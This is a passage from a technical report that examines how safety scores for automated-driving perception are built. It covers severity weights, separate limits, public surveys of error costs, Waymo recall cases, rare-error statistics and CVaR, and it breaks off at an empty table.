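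Giving missed pedestrians a higher weight would not stop good results on one measure from compensating for bad results on another. With any weight above 12, A would fail on the sum too, but a detector that missed six pedestrians and made no other errors would still pass unless the weight were above 240. A weight of 241 would raise the limit for the sum to 1,445. A detector that missed no pedestrians could then miss 481 vehicles and still pass, although the separate limit allows only 30.

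Separate limits can also give a bad answer. The detector that missed six pedestrians and made no other errors fails, while one that missed five pedestrians and 30 vehicles, mistook 20 pedestrians for vehicles and raised 110 false alarms passes. By the original weights, the detector that fails scores 24 and the one that passes scores 260. Few people would prefer the one that passes. This is the best argument for a sum, and it is stronger if the limit of five was a rough guess.

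### Sorting missed pedestrians

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, sort pedestrians into categories and calculate a separate miss rate for each, but still use one of these rates as their main score. They wanted to correct a fault in the usual test on CityPersons, a set of labelled street images. That test leaves out pedestrians who are more than 35 per cent hidden, even if they are standing directly in front of the car.

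Their five categories contain the following numbers of pedestrians:

| Category | Pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Clearly visible, in the foreground | 348 |
| Clearly visible, in the background | 1,269 |
| Partly hidden by objects | 364 |
| Partly hidden by other people | 438 |
| Partly hidden by both | 130 |

The foreground ends 22 metres from the car, the distance an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h on a slippery road, including a safety margin. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, which would move many pedestrians from the background to the foreground.

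Feifel and colleagues also sort false alarms by type. A box that is the wrong size or slightly out of place around a real pedestrian disturbs the car less than a "ghost", a reported pedestrian with nobody nearby. The researchers trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and averaged each detector's miss rate over nine confidence thresholds. For their main score, they chose the thresholds by the number of ghosts per image rather than all false alarms.

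| Design | Usual test | Foreground, all false alarms | Foreground, ghosts only | Detectors that missed someone in the foreground at every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 1 of 11 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0 of 11 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 2 of 11 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 4 of 11 |

FPN-ResNet-50 ranks last in the usual test but second on the main score, where its confidence interval overlaps the leader's. MDLA-UP-34 drops from second place in the usual test to last place on the main score. The usual test mostly reflects how well a detector finds small, distant pedestrians, so a manufacturer that relied on it could choose the wrong design.

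The last column shows that four of the FPN-ResNet-50 detectors would fail a rule requiring them to find everyone in the foreground, even at the lowest threshold tested. None of the MDLA-UP-34 detectors would fail it, although that design has the worst main score. The evidence is weak, because each detector that failed missed only one of the 348 pedestrians. But it shows that a detector can have a good average within a category and still fail a strict limit for that category.

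Setting a detector to miss fewer people also makes it report more ghosts. Even the detector with the lowest foreground miss rate reported about one ghost for every two images at the threshold where it reached that rate. A tracker might filter out many of them, but not necessarily all. Feifel and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the main score together with the lowest foreground miss rate and the number of ghosts at that threshold.

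### Release is a single decision

A supporter of single scores can reply that a release is a yes or a no in the end, so somebody has to combine the measures anyway. This is true. The rule that every measure must be within its limit is itself a way of combining them, and it fits into one number:

Score = the largest of m₁/L₁, m₂/L₂, …, mₙ/Lₙ

A detector passes if the score is at most 1. Detector A scores 10/5, or 2, so it fails regardless of any improvement on vehicles or false alarms. A single number can therefore enforce separate limits. Volk and colleagues' 2020 metric already has a rule of this kind, under which one missed object that would probably lead to a death reduces the score to 0. EPSM partly does the same by giving more weight to the worse of its two scores.

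Reporting many numbers doesn't stop good results from offsetting bad ones. If a release committee reviews twenty measures and excuses one failure because the other nineteen look good, it is in effect adding them up with weights nobody has written down. The underlying disagreement is about which good results should be allowed to offset which bad ones.

Even supporters of separate limits allow some compensation. Warg and colleagues add up the incidents that lead to the same class of harm, so fewer deaths in one type of collision leave room for more in another. Salay and colleagues divide one "risk budget" among hazards of equal severity, and recommend parallel arguments for different severities. Compensation within one level of severity is easier to defend than adding missed pedestrians to false alarms, because the quantities are of the same kind and need no weights.

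A single limit on deaths can still be unfair. Warg and colleagues warn that if children were harder to avoid than adults, a vehicle could stay within the limit even though everyone it killed was a child. They consider this hardly acceptable, even if the total were low compared with human drivers. A separate limit for children would prevent it, and the same reasoning could support limits for wheelchair users, cyclists or driving at night.

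Each additional limit needs its own test data, and the detector must be able to make the distinction that the limit depends on. Warg and colleagues give the example of pedestrians with haemophilia, who are at greater risk in a collision but look like everyone else to a camera. More limits also give a good detector more chances to fail by bad luck. If it has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. A manufacturer might therefore reserve strict limits for the harms it would not trade off against anything else, and use a weighted sum to rank the detectors that meet those limits.

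## Who sets the weights, and whether rankings survive a change in them

Whoever ranks detectors with a weighted sum has to choose the weights. Detector A beat detector B by 220 to 286 with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which give each plus sign in Cheng and colleagues' table one point. But the plus signs only put the errors in order. Each extra plus sign could just as well multiply the weight by ten:

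| Error | New weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as background | 1,000 | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 |
| Vehicle reported as background | 100 | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 50 × 100 = 5,000 |
| Pedestrian reported as vehicle | 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 30 × 10 = 300 |
| Background reported as pedestrian | 1 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| Weighted confusion score | | 12,200 | 9,360 |

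B is now ahead, with a score 23 per cent lower than A's, the same margin by which A led before. Both sets of weights follow the order of the plus signs, so people can agree completely on which errors are worse and still disagree about which detector is safer.

### When the weights don't matter

Changing the weights cannot reverse the ranking of two detectors if one is no worse than the other on every kind of error, because each term in its sum is then no larger than the matching term in the other's. If B had missed 12 pedestrians instead of 4 and raised 110 false alarms instead of 60, A would be better on all four kinds of error, and the weights would not affect the ranking.

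Such clear wins are probably uncommon among good detectors. Lowering the confidence threshold usually reduces misses but adds false alarms, so even two settings of the same detector will rarely meet the condition. The condition also gets harder to meet as the evaluator distinguishes more kinds of error.

If everyone accepts the order of the errors, a weaker condition is enough. The evaluator adds up the counts from the worst error downwards:

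| Errors counted so far | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 10 | 4 |
| and missed vehicles | 30 | 54 |
| and pedestrians reported as vehicles | 40 | 84 |
| and false alarms | 140 | 144 |

A detector that is no higher in any row wins with every set of weights in that order, because the weighted score is the sum of each row multiplied by the step from its weight down to the next. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, every step is 1, and A's score is 10 + 30 + 40 + 140 = 220. With the new weights, the steps are 900, 90, 9 and 1. A is lower in every row except the top one, so B can win only if a missed pedestrian counts far more than a missed vehicle.

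### Asking the public

How much more it should count is partly an ethical question, which engineers have no special authority to answer. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) therefore put it to the public in *What Should AI See?*, a follow-up to the earlier experiment with "altruistic" and "egoistic" costs. In their online survey, 520 people gave 5,045 answers between June 2019 and November 2020.

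Each participant saw street scenes with one object highlighted and rated how bad it would be if the software mistook that object for something else. The scale had seven levels, from 1 to 1,000,000, with 1 meaning no worse than mistaking a car for a bus. The researchers chose this wide range because smaller differences between ratings hardly change a network's output. They randomly assigned participants to imagine themselves as either a passenger in the car or another road user.

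The table gives the average weights for the four confusions that matter for detectors A and B, converted from the published powers of ten. "Vehicle" includes bicycles, and "road" stands in for background. The last two rows apply these weights to A and B, with a false alarm counting as 1.

| | Passengers | Other road users | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person taken for road | 55,000 | 324,000 | 447,000 | 40,000 |
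| Vehicle taken for road | 9,300 | 51,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Person taken for vehicle | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Road taken for person | 5,200 | 10,700 | 13,800 | 5,400 |
| Score of detector A | 243 | 499 | 468 | 232 |
| Score of detector B | 199 | 424 | 300 | 236 |

Women rated overlooking a person about 11 times as severe as men did. B is clearly safer under the women's ratings, but A is very slightly ahead under the men's. All four groups also departed from the order of the plus signs by rating a false alarm for a person as worse than mistaking a person for a vehicle. The public might therefore not accept even the order that both sets of weights above share.

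To test whether the groups really differed, the researchers shuffled the answers among them a million times. No shuffle produced a difference between women and men as large as the actual one, while about 0.5 per cent did so for the two perspectives. The test probably overstates the certainty somewhat, because each person gave nearly ten answers on average and answers from the same person are likely to be similar.

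Chan and colleagues then used each group's costs in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They counted a person as overlooked unless the network recognised more than half of that person's pixels. The two distances in the table are the braking distances they assumed for 50 and 30 km/h:

| Costs set by | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Precision for people |
|---|---|---|---|
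| Passengers | 534 | 77 | 85.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 85.6% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 86.0% |
| Other road users | 607 | 82 | 86.2% |
| Equal costs | 745 | 90 | 88.2% |

The groups that rated overlooking a person as most severe got the networks that overlooked more people. They had also rated the opposite mistake, reporting a person who isn't there, as more severe than other groups did, and only the ratio between the ratings affects the network. For example, other road users rated taking a vehicle for a person 2.3 times as severe as taking a person for a vehicle, while passengers rated the two the same. That may well have made the network more reluctant to report a person when the object could also be a vehicle. Participants are unlikely to have wanted this result.

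The survey asked people to judge both how likely a confusion is to end in a crash and how bad the crash would be. The public has a fair claim to be heard on how bad a crash is, but no particular knowledge of how likely it is. Respondents rated the survey "challenging" on average, and some wrote that they couldn't foresee the consequences of their answers. They were also volunteers, so their averages may not match those of the population. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using the weights in cars.

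Still, the network found more people with any group's costs than with equal costs. At the longer distance, it overlooked 73 more people with the worst group's costs than with the best group's, and a further 138 with equal costs. Using the groups' costs lowered precision by 2 to 3 percentage points. For setting up this network, using unequal costs at all mattered more than whose costs they were. That is reassuring for a developer, but less so for someone choosing between A and B, because the choice of group can decide the result.

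### Where existing scores get their numbers

The designers of the two Tübingen scores chose most of the weights themselves. Volk and colleagues gave their 2020 metric evenly spaced factors, 0.75 for minor injuries and 0.5 for serious ones, because stricter values would make the score drop so fast that the classes would be hard to tell apart. This is a sensible way to make a scale readable, but it isn't based on how much worse a serious injury is than a minor one.

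The spacing between the severity factors can decide a ranking. Suppose one detector has a quality score of 0.5 and its worst miss risks minor injuries, while another has a score of 0.8 and its worst miss risks serious injuries. Multiplying by the factors for minor injuries (0.75) and serious injuries (0.5) gives final scores of 0.375 and 0.4, so the detector with the more dangerous miss ranks higher. If the factor for serious injuries were 0.45, that detector would score 0.36 and rank lower. Volk and colleagues report no test of other values.

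EPSM is better grounded, since Gamerdinger and colleagues took its injury formulas from earlier studies of real crashes, but its threshold of one half discards part of what the formulas show. For the 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, only the 80 per cent probability of death or serious injury affects the severity, while the 5 per cent probability of death has no effect. (The paper doesn't state the unit of speed, but it must be km/h. In metres per second, a 40-year-old would still have an even chance of surviving an impact at about 250 km/h.)

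An 80-year-old hit at the same speed is about six times as likely to die, but the severity rises only from 0.64 to 0.74. That increase comes entirely from the higher probability of death or serious injury.

The conversion also differs between pedestrians and car occupants. At a 50 per cent probability of serious injury, a pedestrian gets a severity of 0.4 and a car occupant 0.2. Gamerdinger and colleagues don't explain the difference, but perhaps they wanted to give extra weight to people without a vehicle to protect them. The two injury studies also define serious injury differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

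Gamerdinger and colleagues don't derive the factors of 16 and 4 for the two worst misses either. They explain only that one dangerous miss should count for more than several good detections. Suppose a scene contains five objects, all with a criticality of 1. One detector misses only a pedestrian with a severity of 0.8, and another misses only three cars with a severity of 0.5 each:

| Factors for the worst misses | Misses the pedestrian | Misses three cars |
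|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, then 1 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 4, 2, then 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| All 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The factors of 4 and 2 also emphasise the worst miss, but they reverse the ranking. For some other settings, such as the fifth power that combines the object and lane scores, Gamerdinger and colleagues refer to extensive tests of alternatives but don't publish the results. Such tests can show which settings make the score behave as its designers want, but not whether the designers want the right thing.

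Each weight combines an estimate of how likely a harm is with a judgement of how bad it is. Better crash data would improve the estimate, such as how likely a pedestrian is to die when hit at 50 km/h, but can't settle how many serious injuries are as bad as one death. Engineers and accident researchers could reasonably estimate the probabilities, while the public or its representatives judge how the harms compare. None of the scores above separates the two, so a critic who objects to a weight can't easily tell whether they disagree with the probability or the comparison of harms.

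### A utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, a US robotaxi company, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The car was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software of all 672 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

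- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score or explain how it came to be too low. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do, which is close to what this report calls severity. If so, the software that drove the car used a wrong severity weight. The case shows that engineers can misjudge how dangerous even an ordinary object like a utility pole is. It doesn't show that any published safety score is wrong, because the damage score wasn't part of a metric for evaluating detectors.

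The software evidently registered the pole, because it gave the pole a score, so an ordinary evaluation might have counted a correct detection. A safety score that used the same low value for the pole would have treated even a miss as nearly harmless. When the same people set the weights for the driving software and for its evaluation, both can contain the same mistake.

The low damage score also wasn't enough to cause the collision without the gap in the map. Waymo corrected both, and by 6 June every affected car had the new software and map. The Robot Report describes the software update as a correction of the low damage score.

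A more recent recall may also involve wrong priorities. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The report doesn't make clear whether the cars misjudged the danger of the closed lanes or didn't recognise them.

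### Publishing the weights

Defenders of weighted scores can cite the pole case in favour of published weights, since outsiders can't argue that a weight is too low if they don't know it exists. People outside Waymo learned of the damage score only because the company had to report a defect, and they still didn't learn its value. The summary by NHTSA (2024) describes the problem only as a possible failure to avoid a pole or similar object. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, without mentioning any score. Cheng and colleagues' plus signs and the factors in EPSM are open to criticism because their designers published them.

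Publication also lets others repeat the calculation with different weights and see when the result changes, which is called a sensitivity analysis. For A and B it takes a few minutes. The table starts from the original weights and changes one at a time without breaking the order:

| Error | Original weight | Possible range | B moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as background | 4 | above 3 | above 15 |
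| Vehicle reported as background | 3 | 2 to 4 | never |
| Pedestrian reported as vehicle | 2 | 1 to 3 | never |
| Background reported as pedestrian | 1 | 0 to 2 | never |

This is far more useful than "A scores 220 and B scores 286" because it reduces the dispute to whether one missed pedestrian is worse than 15 false alarms. Many people would probably say it is, and B is the better choice for them.

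However, changing one weight at a time can miss combinations that change the ranking. If a missed pedestrian counts 12 and a false alarm 1.8, B wins by 366 to 380, although neither change alone would have put it ahead. A thorough analysis therefore varies all the weights together, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi did with 1,500 combinations of limits. It also needs the separate error counts, because readers can't try other weights if an evaluator publishes only the total and the weights used.

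A sensitivity analysis can't determine which weights are right, and if the ranking changes within the range of weights that people find reasonable, the score doesn't separate the two detectors. It also matters when the evaluator fixes the weights, because a manufacturer that already knows the error counts can look for weights that favour its own product. The maker of A could publish weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the maker of B could publish 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and both could truthfully say they followed the same order of severity.

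## What an average does to rare, severe errors

Even a weight of a million has no effect on an error that doesn't occur in the test. Suppose a detector misses people who are lying in the road, and the car meets one in 1 of every 100,000 cases. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen cases has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a person:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

If a rare, severe error appears in only one test out of ten, its count in the other nine is zero, and giving the error more weight doesn't change those nine scores. Collecting more data makes the error more likely to appear, but averaging it with thousands of good results can still hide it.

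Rare errors also make detectors hard to rank. Suppose a second detector makes an unrelated but equally dangerous error in 2 of every 100,000 cases. Its error is twice as likely to cause harm as the first detector's, yet in about 74 per cent of tests with 10,000 cases, neither detector will make its error.

### The rule of three

A detector that makes no dangerous error in n cases may still have an error rate p above zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually put the upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, where this probability falls to 5 per cent:

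(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small trials of new treatments, where a particular side effect can easily fail to appear. If none of ten patients has the side effect, the upper limit on its rate is still 26 per cent.

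If the detector makes no errors in 10,000 cases, we can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That limit is 30 times the rate in the example. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without an error, or about 474,000 with one error.

Even with a separate limit for each class of harm, a test can fail to reveal rare, severe errors. In Feifel and colleagues' test, each of the MDLA-UP-34 detectors found all 348 foreground pedestrians at its lowest threshold. By the rule of three, a detector with that result could still miss up to 0.9 per cent of foreground pedestrians in service, at 95 per cent confidence.

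### Counting frames or scenarios

The rule requires independent cases, and video frames are not independent. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from only 159 scenarios, or about 31 frames per scenario. If a detector completed a test of that size without a dangerous miss, the upper limit would be 0.06 per cent (3/4,995) counting each frame as a case, but 1.9 per cent (3/159) counting each scenario as one.

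The first limit is a rate per frame and the second a rate per scenario. For a detector that misses an object either throughout a scenario or not at all, they describe the same thing, and only the higher one is justified. Most real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent cases the frames are worth:

Independent cases ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

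Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per scenario and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.1, the 4,995 frames are equivalent to about 1,240 independent ones, and the limit is 0.24 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 310, and the limit is 1 per cent.

Single frames are also a poor unit because one missed frame rarely causes a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses Salay and colleagues' example of a stopped car ahead, where the event to count is 14 misses in a row during one approach. If an approach lasts 55 frames, 5,000 frames contain only about 90 approaches. Even if the event never occurs in the test, the upper confidence limit on its rate is 3.3 per cent per approach.

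### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate per mile) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

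Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fleet's fatality rate to within 20 per cent would require (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by their hypothetical fleet. A safer fleet would need more miles, twice as many if its fatality rate were half the human rate.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the exact formula for a test without failures. They use the normal approximation only when more than 30 events are expected. Their result for injuries is much less discouraging, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without a reported injury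 would be enough.

Someone evaluating a detector has more data to work with than someone counting deaths, because a car meets pedestrians far more often than it kills anyone. But the evaluator then has to show how missed detections lead to deaths, which is the hard part of a safety case.

### Getting by with fewer cases

BMW faced this problem with a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how the company argued for the system's release. They use the term "Approval Trap" for building a vehicle first and then trying to prove its failure rate by road tests alone. To avoid this, they estimate how often each component fails and calculate the whole system's failure rate from those estimates.

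In one of their examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect her. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's probability of a miss as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

The three sensors' estimated probabilities of missing a pedestrian are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, so even a sensor with no recorded misses doesn't get a probability of zero. (The same values are printed ten times too low in a later example in the paper.) If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

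The hundredfold saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which 1,000 encounters can't confirm. Suppose that heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The system would then be about ten times more likely to fail, but only one in ten tests of 1,000 encounters would include such a case. Werling and colleagues defend the assumption by using different kinds of sensors and training them on separate data. Where engineers know of a common cause, they recommend estimating the failures separately for each condition. They also concede that the strength of such a dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures, and that they gave up some realism in their numbers for clarity.

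Another approach, importance sampling, is to make the rare cases more common in a simulator and correct for this afterwards. If people lying in the road appear 1,000 times as often in the simulation as in real life, a test of 10,000 cases will contain about 100 of them instead of 0.1. Each miss of such a person is counted as a thousandth of a miss. If the detector misses all 100, the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate.

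*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two methods of this family to a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found rare failures where ordinary random testing found none. The paper groups these failures by their patterns of sensor noise so that engineers can trace them to flaws in perception. This is useful for development, but it doesn't measure how often the failures occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator for the failure rate, with an accuracy guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

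Importance sampling still requires somebody to think of the rare case, or at least a simulator that can produce it. It also requires knowing how often the case occurs in real driving. If people lie in the road ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the estimated risk from that case will be ten times too low.

When failures are few, any estimate of their rate is uncertain, and ignoring that uncertainty can make the final result wrong. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) tested this in a driving simulator with an emergency braking system and a stationary car. The researchers measured how often a camera network recognised the car at each distance, and used these probabilities to predict how often the braking system would be safe. The predicted range always contained the true value when they included confidence intervals for the probabilities, and never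 did when they used the measured probabilities alone. The test covered only one obstacle in one simulator, but it is a good reason to publish an interval with any safety score.

### One bad miss among many good detections

When the dangerous error does appear in the data, the evaluator has to decide how to combine it with the other results. If errors are weighted by severity and summed, one error with a weight of 1,000 counts as much as 1,000 errors with a weight of 1. Anyone who accepts the weights has to accept this, because it is what a weight of 1,000 means. But a reader who sees only the total can't tell which of the two happened, and a manufacturer would respond to them very differently.

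The factors of 16, 4 and 1 in EPSM are meant to keep the worst miss visible. To test them, take a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, which corresponds to a 40-year-old hit at about 77 km/h. The detector misses this pedestrian but finds two other objects with criticalities of 0.5 and 0.2. If detected objects add nothing to the numerator, the object score is

1 − (16 × 0.9) / (16 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 1 − 14.4/18.2 = 0.21

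Now add twenty more detected objects, each with a criticality of 0.5. The numerator stays at 14.4, the denominator rises by 10 to 28.2, and the score rises to 0.49. The pedestrian is in exactly as much danger as before, but the grade improves from "very bad" to "bad". (Gamerdinger and colleagues don't specify the order of the detected objects, which all have a weight of 0. If the least critical came first, the scores would be 0.17 and 0.47, which are two grades apart.)

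Suppose eleven people are on a busy crossing, all so close to a car doing 50 km/h that EPSM sets their criticality to 1. The detector finds ten of them and misses a 40-year-old man, whose severity at this speed is 0.64. The score is 1 − 10.24/29, or 0.65, which EPSM grades as "good", although the man has an 80 per cent chance of death or serious injury if the car hits him.

Objects with a criticality near zero hardly change the score, so a detector can't improve it much by finding parked cars in the distance. But averaging dilutes a miss most when many people or vehicles are close to the car, which is also when a miss is most likely to matter.

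Averaging over frames further reduces the effect of the miss on the score. The worst frame in the test of EPSM had an object score of 0.019, and the mean was 0.697. If that mean covers all 4,995 frames, finding every object in the worst frame would have raised it by only 0.0002, too little for an engineer comparing two versions of the software to notice.

### A score that stops at zero

Volk and colleagues' 2020 metric has the opposite fault within a frame. One miss that would probably be fatal already sets the score to 0, so neither further detections nor further misses change it:

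| Objects in the frame | Object score in EPSM | Score in the 2020 metric |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian missed, two objects detected | 0.21 | 0 |
| The same, with twenty more objects detected | 0.49 | 0 |
| Ten pedestrians missed, two objects detected | 0.12 | 0 |

All the missed pedestrians in the table have a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. Reducing the number of fatal misses in a frame from ten to one would not change the 2020 score, because the collision factor would still be 0. For less severe collisions, the factor is above 0, so extra misses still lower the score by reducing the quality score that the factor multiplies.

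Averaging scores across frames hides a score of 0, even when that score is a reason to refuse a release. If 99 frames score 0.8 and one scores 0, the mean is 0.79, which is "very good" on Volk and colleagues' scale.

This also happened in the test of EPSM, where the 2020 metric fell as low as 0 but had a mean of 0.51. Gamerdinger and colleagues write that this mean represents severe accidents. They are right to worry about those accidents, but the mean doesn't show them, because 0.51 on their own scale stands for a low probability of minor injuries.

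### Scoring only the worst cases

A single score can describe the worst results instead of the average. The simplest such score is the worst case alone, which no number of good frames can offset. But it saturates like the 2020 metric, since it doesn't change if the same disaster happens ten times. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Partially Known Environments* (2021) rejects both the average and the worst case for planning a robot's route, on the grounds that the average ignores unlikely outcomes and the worst case is too conservative.

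A popular compromise is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance and is the average of a fixed share of the worst outcomes. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, define it in two steps:

VaR_α(X) = min{x | F(x) ≥ α}

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ VaR_α(X)]

X is the cost of an outcome, F(x) is the probability that the cost is at most x, and E stands for the average. With α at 0.99, the value at risk (VaR) is the cost that 99 per cent of outcomes don't exceed, and CVaR is the average cost of the worst 1 per cent. As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1, it becomes the worst case. Some publications, such as *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), reverse the scale, so a level near 1 gives the ordinary average.

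Three invented detectors show how the measures differ. Each ran on 10,000 frames and has a total cost of 1,000:

| | 1,000 errors of cost 1 | 100 errors of cost 10 | One error of cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VaR at 99% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% (worst 100 frames) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99.9% (worst 10 frames) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Worst frame | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

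No frame has more than one error. Because many frames tie at a cost of 0, the program has to average exactly the worst 100 or 10 frames instead of every frame that reaches the value at risk. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), which ranks possible plans for a self-driving car, also averages a fixed number of the worst outcomes.

VaR is misleading here because it ranks the detector with the most harmless errors as the most dangerous. It measures the severity at which the worst 1 per cent begins, but not how severe the errors beyond that point are. CVaR takes those errors into account, and it saturates less quickly than the worst case. If the detector in the last column made its error ten times, its CVaR at 99 per cent would rise from 10 to 100.

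CVaR doesn't remove dilution, however. At 99 per cent, one error of cost 1,000 still gives the same CVaR as 100 errors of cost 10, because the other 99 frames among the worst 100 are harmless and bring the average down. Adding 10,000 flawless frames to the test would halve the CVaR of the detector with the single large error, just as it would halve the ordinary average. CVaR separates a rare, severe error from frequent moderate ones only if someone chooses a small enough share of the worst outcomes to average.

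*RiSE-Drive* leaves even more to the designer. Its score is a plan's average result minus two penalties, one for how far the worst outcomes fall below that average and one for how much the results vary. Each penalty has its own coefficient, which is another weight the designer must choose.

CVaR is easier to justify during development, when it isn't needed as proof of safety. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) uses it to train and evaluate a driving network. In training, the network learns only from the examples with the largest errors. According to the paper, this trades some performance in common situations for safer behaviour in rare ones.

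Corso and colleagues use CVaR to estimate how much future cost a perception error could cause once a controller acts on it. They add this estimate to the training loss, so the network learns to avoid the errors with serious consequences. In a test where a controller used camera images to keep a simulated pendulum upright, the average time before failure rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a simulated system that helps aircraft avoid each other, their methods reduced the risk of collision by up to 37 per cent. These results show that training a network to account for the consequences of its errors can improve safety without anyone having to settle on a final score. CVaR is only one part of the method, however, and an ordinary average of future costs might have worked as well.

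### How much data the worst cases need

CVaR discards most of the data by design. In a test the size of EPSM's, with 4,995 frames, a CVaR over the worst 1 per cent would use only 50. At about 31 frames per scenario, those 50 could all come from two scenarios, so one unusual scenario could determine the score.

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives a formula for this loss of accuracy. For costs whose variance is finite, the probability that an estimate based on n independent samples is wrong by more than ε is at most

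8 × exp(−c × n × (1 − α)² × ε²)

where c depends on how the costs are distributed. The important part is (1 − α)². To keep the same guarantee while going from the worst 10 per cent to the worst 1 per cent, an evaluator needs 100 times as many samples. This is an upper bound, and the real need may well be smaller, but even by simple counting ten times as many samples are necessary to have as many in the tail.

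The number of samples required grows faster if a few extreme costs dominate the total. In one case the paper covers, the power is three instead of two, and the same step takes 1,000 times as many samples. An earlier paper, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018), excludes such distributions when deriving its bounds for CVaR, but does not need to for VaR. Scores with a fixed maximum, such as EPSM, avoid this problem because no frame can score below 0. An evaluator who counted deaths would have to consider it, since one collision with a crowded bus stop could outweigh years of other accidents.

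The amount of testing also affects the worst case. An error that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 cases has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 cases but is almost certain to appear in a million. A manufacturer that reports its worst case therefore tends to look worse the more it tests. Comparing detectors on the same data removes this unfairness. When assessing a release, an evaluator can report the number of independent encounters next to the score. If none of those encounters involved a person lying in the road, a detector's failure to detect such people will not affect its average, CVaR or worst case.

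## Whether one score holds across operating conditions

A test that includes every situation a car will meet can still mislead if it includes them in different proportions from those on the road. For example, if detector A is better in daylight and detector B is better in the dark, the test's mix of day and night scenes can determine which one scores higher.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
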